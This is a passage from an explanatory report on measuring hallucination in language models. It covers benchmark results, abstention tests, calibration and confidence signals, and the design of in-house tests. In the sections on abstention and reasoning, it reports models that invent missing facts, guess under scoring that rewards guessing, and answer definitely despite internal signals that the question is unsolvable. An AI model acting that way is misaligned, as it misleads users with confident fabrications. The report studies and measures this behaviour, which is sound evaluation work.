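| GPT-5-nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |

Larger and newer models did better within each family, but even the best one failed on about three quarters of its claims in research and medicine. Web search helped a lot, but the best configuration with search still had a failure rate of about 30%.

The results also show that a short-answer score can be a poor guide to reliability in long answers. On AA-Omniscience in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and GPT-5's, at high reasoning effort, was 81%. On HalluHard, Haiku's rate was 80% and GPT-5's, at medium reasoning effort, was 65%. The benchmarks use different denominators, so the percentages can't be compared between them, but the order of the two models is reversed. Haiku's tendency to decline questions probably did little to lower its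 rate on HalluHard, because models abstain much less in long answers than in short ones, as Fan and colleagues found.

On research questions, 75% of the claims by GPT-5.2 with thinking failed at least one of the two checks. In 28% of claims, the source did not exist as cited. That leaves about 47% that cited a real source which did not fully support them, so a reader who checked only that each paper existed would have missed more than half of the errors.

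Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because paper titles and function names appear in many places online, while the details appear mainly in the full text. The coding results fit this explanation. GPT-5 hallucinated in 29% of its responses about Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, but in over 60% of those about Scala and Elixir.

Sampling a fixed number of claims does not fully remove the incentive to say little, because the test does not measure recall. A model that made only a few safe claims would still get a low error rate. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number keeps models comparable, and it does prevent a very long answer from dominating the score.

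#### Later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found some direct evidence. On research questions, GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them (about 20%) later. The other six models they checked repeated between 4% and 13% of theirs.

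Most incorrect references never came up again, so repetition can hardly be the whole explanation. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In law, for example, the model playing the user was told to be specific and focus on precedents, cases or principles, and more specific questions require rarer facts. A tester could separate the two causes by asking the same follow-up after the original first answer and after a corrected version, then comparing the results.

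In coding, the rate fell over the three turns. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up. A company testing its own assistant should therefore use conversations that develop as its customers' do, because a single figure for "multi-turn" reliability could be too high or too low for its customers.

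#### Reasoning effort

Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much reasoning they do. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46% without reasoning, and 29%, 34% and 26% at low, medium and high effort. Some reasoning clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether more reasoning helps further. The rise at medium effort may be partly chance, because hallucinated claims tend to cluster in the same conversations, so 1,500 claims provide less information than 1,500 independent ones would.

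Claude Opus 4.5's error rate stayed at about 45% at low, medium and high effort, but its answers became more detailed as effort increased. It cited 734 different references at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, so it made more checkable statements. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reader wants the extra detail. DeepSeek's reasoning version did no better than its ordinary one.

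### Why GPT-5 can score 1% and 72%

Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models without web search can have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact. GPT-5 averages 72% on HalluHard. These figures are compatible because the two tests measure quite different things.

The first difference is in their topics. LongFact's questions are about subjects that the web covers extensively, while many HalluHard questions depend on a little-cited paper or a detail in a clinical guideline. Models have the most trouble recalling rare facts like these.

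Unlike LongFact, HalluHard also requires citations. A model could correctly explain how statisticians handle patients who drop out of a survival study and still cite the wrong paper.

The definition of an error matters at least as much. SAFE accepts a claim if its search results support it. HalluHard's judge accepts a claim only if the cited source supports it, so a true statement with the wrong source passes SAFE but fails HalluHard. The judge can also reject a reference for a small mistake in the citation. It rejected one to a physics article, which a human checker had accepted, because the answer gave the pages as 637–644 instead of the 637–645 in the publisher's record.

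The 72% average also covers three turns of conversation, and a quarter of it comes from coding, where one invented function makes the whole response count as a failure. That figure is for GPT-5 with reasoning off, and the average was 65% with reasoning on.

Fan and colleagues did not vary these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. Reading full sources instead of snippets probably contributed only a little, because when SAFE checked the same research claims for the same two kinds of failure, it agreed with people only slightly less often than HalluHard's judge did.

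The LongFact figure is probably closer to what users will experience with an assistant that explains familiar subjects in general terms. HalluHard is the better guide for one that drafts legal memos citing authorities. Neither result supports a claim like "GPT-5 is wrong 72% of the time", because many of the claims that failed on HalluHard may well have been true.

### Asking the same question again

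Suppose a model answers 96% of questions correctly on a single try. If a tester asks every question five times, the share it gets right all five times could be anywhere from about 82% to 96%.

A model that scores 96% on a single try may do worse when it has to answer each question correctly five times. If its errors are random, it has a 4% chance of failing any question on each try, so it gets all five tries right on 0.96⁵, or about 82%, of the questions. If it always fails the same 4% of questions, the share stays at 96%. A mixture gives something in between. For example, a model that always answers 92% of the questions correctly and has an even chance on each try at the other 8% also scores 96% on a single try, but it gets all five right on 92% + 8%/32, or about 92%, of the questions.

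In general, if *q* is the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and the tries are independent, then

$$\text{right on one try} = \text{mean of } q \qquad\qquad \text{right on all } k \text{ tries} = \text{mean of } q^k$$

Users can reduce random errors by asking a question several times and taking the majority answer. If each try had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers would be wrong on fewer than one question in a thousand. If the model instead got the same 4% of questions wrong every time, the majority would still be wrong on 4%. A user who took the agreement as confirmation would then be worse off for having asked again.

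A stable overall score does not show which kind of error a model makes. When Jackson and colleagues repeated AA-Omniscience, the totals barely moved, but individual answers could still have changed, with gains on some questions cancelling losses on others. To find out, a tester has to compare the runs question by question.

#### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measures consistency on simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout but keep the difficulty the same. For every original prompt, at least three of four people who tried it got it right.

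Each model answered every prompt six times, without search or other tools. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}$$

One wrong answer out of six reduces a prompt's score from 1 to 1/3. For a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the scores of its four prompts, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The measure is severe. If a model answers three prompts correctly on all six tries and misses one try on the fourth, it is right 96% of the time (23 of 24 answers) but scores only 33% for the family.

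The table shows scores, in per cent, for five of the 18 models at their highest effort settings. The third column is the single-try score raised to the fourth power, which is the expected score if errors were random.

| Model | One try | Four tries, if errors were random | Four tries, measured | Whole family, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 91.5 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 83.5 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
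| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 76.1 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 69.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 31.3 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

When the prompt stayed the same, the best models mostly made the same errors each time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries almost as often as on a single try, so asking it again would rarely have helped. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, was less consistent, and its result lies about two thirds of the way from completely random errors to errors that recur on every try.

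Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. A model that failed one prompt in a family usually got the other three right, and failing one was only a weak sign that it would fail another. The family scores of the 12 best models were only 2 to 8 points higher than they would have been if failures on the four prompts had been independent. Some variants were hard for nearly every model. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three prompts. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

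Extra reasoning helped with text much more than with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

These percentages should not be applied to factual recall, because misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and only three of the 136 families are about recognising that something never happened or doesn't exist. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the test is harder than a random sample of simple requests.

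The method carries over well to factual questions, however. A tester could write four versions of each question and ask each version six times, which takes 24 answers per fact. Calderon and colleagues similarly required four correct answers before counting a fact as known. But such a test should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which makes sense when the task is to count mugs. Doing so lowered the family score of Claude Opus 5.5 by about four points.

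#### Full Fact's daily questions

Asking a question six times in quick succession can't reveal changes over weeks, such as those that follow a company's update to its model. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test for such changes. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines a chatbot as consistent if it gives "materially the same answer" over time and when people ask in different ways. Differences in the answers' wording alone don't count against it.

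For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the project's first report in 2026, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. People then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They assessed consistency, factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

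The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation about some of the more sensitive topics. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped answering coherently. Chatbots also repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

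Each of the 22 questions is worth 4.5 percentage points, so the sample is too small to rank chatbots that perform similarly. It is better suited to finding types of error that a larger automatic test might miss. The outdated answers are an example, because a test that checks only consistency would not catch a chatbot that gave last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks.

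## Testing whether a model can tell what it does not know

A tester can check whether a model declines the right questions by asking each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction never to decline.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions both ways. The table gives the results as percentages.

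| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini, told never to decline | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to decline | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, but it gained only about 6 correct answers. It was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. These are net figures, because some answers may have changed between the two runs, but GPT-5-mini was clearly declining mostly questions it would have got wrong. o4-mini had about as much factual knowledge but guessed at nearly everything.

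### Why models guess

The same paper updates an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 OpenAI preprint. The argument explains why a model makes factual errors after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and why later training doesn't remove them.

#### Rare facts

Suppose that the training text contains no errors at all. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with a task that looks easier, which is reading a statement and deciding whether it is valid. Any language model can do this second task if a tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. Let *m* be the share of statements that the model misclassifies in a test where half are true and half are random errors. The share *e* of false statements among those the model writes then satisfies

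$$e \ge 2m - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

*V* is the number of plausible statements that are valid, *E* is the number that are false, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is at the cutoff. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Calibration produces the errors. If 20% of real text consists of facts the model rates as unlikely, a calibrated model also writes statements it rates as unlikely 20% of the time. Nearly all of those statements are false because, for example, each person has 364 wrong birthdays and only one right one. Spelling causes far fewer errors because it follows patterns a model can learn.

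The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many facts are missing from it. An ecologist reasons in the same way: if many species have turned up only once in a survey, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$e \ge s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

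where *s* is the share of training examples that are such one-off facts, *K* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With birthdays, an *s* of 20% and 100 million examples, the bound is about 18% before subtracting δ. With one million examples it is only about 8%, so the simple rule that the error rate is at least *s* works best for very large training sets.

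*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this relationship that did not account for questions or refusals. Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship. But it does not explain every kind of error, such as models' notorious habit of inventing references to books and papers, even though real ones usually appear many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

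The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's preprint describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text poorly.

#### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but tests that count only correct answers give developers a reason not to do this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which a refusal might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

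Guessing also explains o4-mini's lead in accuracy on the ordinary SimpleQA questions. When neither model could decline, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead.

Changing the reward in training seems to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. It is less certain that changing public benchmarks would have the same effect. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a new scoring rule directly affects training only when the benchmark is also used as training data. Otherwise it works through developers' choices about which models to release, and Kalai and colleagues do not measure how strongly benchmark scores influence those choices.

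### When to decline

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and a refusal scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering is worth *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. This is positive when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, this gives the 50% threshold of the AA-Omniscience index. If an error costs nine times as much as a right answer gains (λ = 9), the model should answer only above 90%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points in the first case and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point in the second. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but by its own formula the penalty should be 3.)

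Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into each question, so that a model can guess in a quiz and decline to answer when errors are serious. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

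Small open models respond even less to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They declined slightly less often when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made them decline more. Moon then added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, this raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point.

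The wording of the prompt affected the models much more than the stakes did. A tester who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models had taken the stakes into account. To check, the tester needs to vary the threshold and see whether the model declines more questions as the threshold rises and never answers one it declined at a lower threshold.

Some of the difficulty is in applying the rule, even when the model has the probability it needs. In another test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, told them its probability of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The threshold still made little difference to their choices. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this exercise, but their refusals on ordinary questions hardly changed with the threshold.

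Training did not fully solve the problem either. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to decline questions according to a stated confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered about 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt. For models like these, it is safer to compute a confidence signal and apply the threshold outside the model.

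### How to compute a confidence signal

#### Answer probability

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, usually written as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where *x* is the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.68. Longer answers score lower simply because they have more tokens, so many testers use perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging the logarithms. A further difficulty is that the probability depends on wording as well as facts. A model may be certain that the answer is Paris but undecided between "Paris" and "It is Paris".

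A related signal, token entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used it to steer small models towards abstaining when neither their memory nor the supplied text seemed to hold the answer. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B's F-score for answering was 72 with this method, up from 60 with a plain instruction to abstain when necessary. Its F-score for abstaining rose only from 52 to 55.

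#### Stated confidence

A tester can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to be too high. In Moon's tests they were nearly always close to 100%. In another version, called P(True), the tester shows the model its own answer in a new conversation, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to "correct" instead of its reply. Moon averaged this probability over both orders of the two options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

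#### Agreement among samples

A model that has no stable answer to a question may give several different ones when asked repeatedly, like the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such conflicts as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to support any of its answers.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in 2024, measures this disagreement without penalising differences in wording. The tester samples several answers, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. If a share *p* of the answers falls into each group, the semantic entropy is

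$$H = -\sum_{\text{groups}} p \log p$$

If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they split 7, 2 and 1 among three meanings, it is 0.80, and if all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30. Like a majority vote, the method can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues tested a version that needs less compute. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The table shows results as percentages of all questions. The percentages for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

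| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct answers from every model, so a team that looked only at accuracy would reject it.

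#### Internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A tester with access to these can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether a statement is true. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Running a probe takes very little computation, but training one requires statements already labelled as true or false.

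### Ranking and calibration

A confidence signal can rank answers well but give misleading percentages, or the reverse. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Halving every confidence score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order would stay the same.

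Calibration concerns the percentages themselves. If a model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about 80 should be correct. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. A low error is no proof of reliability. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could be wrong every time and still have a calibration error of zero, provided it gave each answer 0% confidence.

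Moon trained three versions of OLMo 3 to state better confidence figures, and two of them gave 29% for almost every answer. Their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy than the original model's inflated figures were, but a constant figure can't identify which answers are wrong. Across the three versions, the AUROC was 0.29 below that of the signal they had learned from.

Ordinary training can damage a model's calibration without harming its ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In Moon's tests of four model families, training on human or machine preferences raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. After a simple rescaling of the probabilities, both calibration and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, were about the same as before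 that training stage.

Ranking is enough for a service with a fixed budget, such as one whose staff can review the least confident 10% of answers. It also helps decide which questions should trigger a search. Showing users a percentage and applying the λ/(1 + λ) rule both require calibration. A signal that ranks well can be calibrated by checking a sample of answers and measuring how often those with each score are correct.

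This correction may not carry over to other questions. Moon calibrated P(True) on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied a 75% threshold to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The models answered too many questions and did worse than if they had declined everything. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made them more cautious than necessary, which did less harm. A company should therefore calibrate on questions like those its users ask, and recalibrate if the questions change.

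### A comparison of 18 methods

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods for judging whether a claim is true, using nine datasets and three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. The claims came from people, templates and other language models. Each method was given only the claim, without the question that had prompted it, so the comparison left out methods that sample repeated answers, such as semantic entropy.

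They also introduced a probe called INTRA. For each of the model's middle layers, INTRA averages the activations over the claim's tokens, using learned weights. A simple classifier turns each layer's average into a probability. INTRA then puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale and combines them into one score. The table gives average AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Average AUROC |
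|---|---|
| Token entropy | 61.4 |
| Perplexity | 67.5 |
| Probability of the whole claim | 68.8 |
| Stated confidence | 72.0 |
| Sheeps, an earlier probe | 72.0 |
| INTRA | 73.3 |
| Stated confidence with search results | 77.5 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 84.0 |

INTRA had the best average of the methods that used the small models without search, but its lead was narrow and depended on the model. On Llama 3.1 it scored 77.7, the same as stated confidence with search results, and took about a twentieth of the computing time. On Phi-4-mini it scored 69.5, below two older probes that scored about 73. All but one of the trained probes learned from claims based on PopQA, and several did much worse on other kinds of claims.

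Asking the model for a confidence figure worked nearly as well as INTRA and required no training, although the model had to see ten examples and reason first. This method was unreliable in languages other than English, where up to 58% of inputs led to refusals or similar failures. The probability the model assigned to the whole claim did poorly on the rarest subjects, where a warning would be most useful.

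GPT-4.1, a much larger model, beat every method that used the small models, including the one with search. Using a larger model as the checker may therefore help more than refining the signal, if the choice of model is open. INTRA's AUROC of 73 means that, given one true claim and one false claim, it ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

### Withholding the least confident answers

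Moon's results show what a moderately good signal achieves in practice. The 12 small models answered 500 short questions, and Moon withheld every answer whose calibrated P(True) was at or below a threshold. The table shows averages across the models, with the first row and last two columns calculated from Moon's figures.

| Confidence required | Questions answered | Accuracy of answers given | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
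|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 47% | 47 | 53 |
| Above 50% | 46% | 71% | 33 | 13 |
| Above 75% | 17% | 82% | 14 | 3 |
| Above 90% | 4% | 89% | 4 | Less than 1 |

The 50% threshold removes about 40 wrong answers and 14 correct ones, which is worthwhile for most purposes. Raising it to 75% removes only 10 more wrong answers but also removes 19 more correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. A perfect signal would have kept all 47 correct answers and removed every wrong one.

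These figures are somewhat optimistic because Moon calibrated the signal on questions from the same set. The last row is also based on only about 20 answers from each model.

### Invented and obscure items

The choice of questions can make a model look much better at recognising its limits than it is. Many tests ask about things that don't exist, because any definite answer must then be wrong. Fan and colleagues checked whether success on such questions carries over to real but obscure subjects. They used the same question templates to ask about fictitious artworks and research papers, and about real works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and real papers with fewer than 50 citations.

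Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training text, while an obscure one may appear just often enough to prompt a guess. Each group had only 50 questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but Bang and colleagues had observed a similar pattern.

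A tester who asks only about invented products or people will probably overestimate how often a model declines to answer when it should. The test should also include real items that the model is unlikely to know, such as a discontinued part or a minor court ruling.

### Does reasoning make models decline less often?

The evidence conflicts on whether a model that reasons before answering is better at declining to answer when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

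Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had trained them, even on mathematics and science questions, and often invented the missing information. Allowing more reasoning improved accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. The automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, which matters less for a difference as large as 24% than for a small one.

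Fan and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning on how often a model declines to answer depends on the model. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions. Some leave out information needed for the answer, such as a dog's weight, while others ask about things the model may know little about, such as an obscure painting. Reasoning can help with the painting by helping the model recall a half-remembered fact, as Calderon and colleagues found with Wikipedia facts, or by showing that the model has no clear memory of it. Reasoning can't supply the dog's missing weight, but a model trained to reach a final number may assume a plausible weight.

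Newer evidence points to training as the main cause of weaker abstention on questions with missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions and attributed the difference to reasoning training. The reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and rewarding more efficient reasoning improved their abstention. Models also sometimes detect the gap and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had internal signals that a problem was unsolvable but did not decline to answer it, and Kirichenko and colleagues saw models express doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer.

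The SimpleQA results fit this explanation. o4-mini declined 3% of the questions and GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the same set, though both reason before answering. Whether a model reasons is therefore a poor guide to how often it will decline. A tester should run the model at the effort setting that users will have. The test should include questions with missing information as well as questions about obscure facts, and enough answerable questions to notice if the model has started declining those too.

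## Building a test for one's own use, and how much data it needs

Published benchmarks can help a company shortlist models, but it can't use them to estimate its own assistant's error rate, because benchmark builders deliberately choose hard questions, rarely about the subjects its customers ask about. To estimate that rate, the company needs a sample of its customers' questions, a reliable way to grade the answers, and a measure of how much the result could vary by chance. A few hundred questions are usually enough for a rough figure, but ruling out rare errors takes thousands.

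### Why a public score does not carry over

FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test from Google DeepMind, shows how much the choice of questions matters. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started from questions that reflected the interests of many users, then picked the least frequent topics because popular ones tend to be easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied provisional answers using search, and the team dropped any question whose answer had no support in Wikipedia. Five open-weight models then answered the remaining questions without search, and the team kept only those that all five got wrong.

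On the 2,104 questions in the final set, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 76% and GPT-5 on 56%. Because the set was filtered, GPT-5's 44% failure rate on it isn't necessarily its failure rate on everything people asked it. Suppose a model fails on 5% of users' questions, and the filter keeps only the 10% that five weaker models all miss. If four fifths of the model's failures are among that 10%, it will fail on 40% of the filtered questions. Working back from 40% to 5% requires knowing how many questions the filter removed and how the model did on them.

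Even light filtering of a test's questions changes the score. As its last cleanup step, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed 73 of the 1,073 questions remaining from OpenAI's SimpleQA because leading models had all answered them correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 58.4 to 55.6.

A filter can also affect the ranking, because a model whose mistakes helped select the questions starts at a disadvantage. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and two newer Claude models lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, while o4-mini gained 2.9. The set changed in other ways too, so the filter may explain only part of these differences. Cheng and colleagues planned to compare proprietary models, so they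 filtered with open-weight models to avoid this problem.

### Contamination

If a benchmark's questions and answers are public, they may end up in a model's training text. The model can then answer correctly without knowing much else about the subject. Benchmark builders therefore keep some questions private. FACTS Parametric has 1,052 public questions and 1,052 private ones. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, runs all the tests itself.

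The close match between models' results on AA-Omniscience's public and private questions is weaker evidence against contamination than it looks. In the original version, Jackson and colleagues partly ensured the match by choosing the 600 public questions so that models' results on them would resemble those on the full set. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis's comparison supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the private ones, but it covers only models tested by the time that version launched, so it provides no evidence about newer models.

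The 0.2-point difference is also an average over 86 models, so one model could have gained 17 points by training on the public questions and moved the average by only 0.2. Comparing a particular model's public and private scores is a better way to check it. On FACTS Parametric, the two scores can differ by about 4 points by chance for a model that gets half the questions right, so only a larger gap would be suspicious.

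Both groups of questions also come from the same pool of difficult specialist material, so a company would learn nothing about its own customers' questions even from a perfect match. Questions from the company's own records have the advantage of being unpublished. The company should check that the model's provider does not train on what it receives, and should replace some of the questions from time to time.

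### Choosing the questions

The best source of test questions is a random sample of what users have asked, taken over a period long enough to include seasonal topics. For a system that has not launched, support emails and searches on the company's website are reasonable substitutes. Questions that staff make up tend to be tidier than real ones, and staff usually know which answers are in the documentation.

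SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues removed such near-duplicates because they wanted a varied test of knowledge. A company estimating its users' experience should instead weight each question by how often users ask it. If 3% of users ask about the deadline for returning goods, that question should count for 3% of the result, although the tester needs to include it only once.

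#### Stratifying by topic, rarity and date

A random sample will contain few of the kinds of questions that models get wrong most often. The tester can fix this by dividing the questions into groups, or strata, and sampling more heavily from the small, difficult ones. The most useful divisions are topic, rarity and date. The tester can measure rarity by how often people ask about a subject or visit pages about it. For date, Jackson and colleagues estimated when the information needed for each answer first became public. A tester can compare that date with the model's training cutoff.

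The overall error rate is then a weighted average. If stratum *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of real questions, and the model is wrong on a share *e*ₕ of the *n*ₕ questions tested from it, then

$$\hat e = \sum_h W_h e_h \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{e_h(1-e_h)}{n_h}}$$

SE is the standard error, which is how far the estimate typically is from the true value because the questions were chosen at random. The table shows an invented example.

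| Questions | Share of real use | Number tested | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 80% | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| Rare subjects | 15% | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Recent changes | 5% | 100 | 40 (40%) |

The system answers 68 of 400 questions wrong, or 17%, but users would see an error rate of only about 8.2%. Leaving out the weights would roughly double the estimated error rate.

The weighted estimate has a margin of about ±2.5 points, hardly better than the ±2.7 from a simple random sample of 400. Stratifying helps more with the small strata. A random sample would include only about 20 questions on recent changes, and the error rate for those would have a margin of ±21 points. With 100 questions, the margin is ±10. The smaller margin matters if the company is considering retrieval mainly for recent facts.

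### Writing the reference answers

Mistakes in the reference answers matter most for accurate models. If a model is wrong on 3% of questions and the reference answers are wrong on another 3%, its measured error rate will be about 6%.

Cheng and colleagues had three people check each question and answer independently. The checkers searched the web instead of relying only on the page supplied, and marked an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if nothing supported it, or if the matter was disputed. When a checker proposed a correction, a new person reviewed it. Most companies won't want to do this much work, but having two people check each question is realistic for a set of 400 questions.

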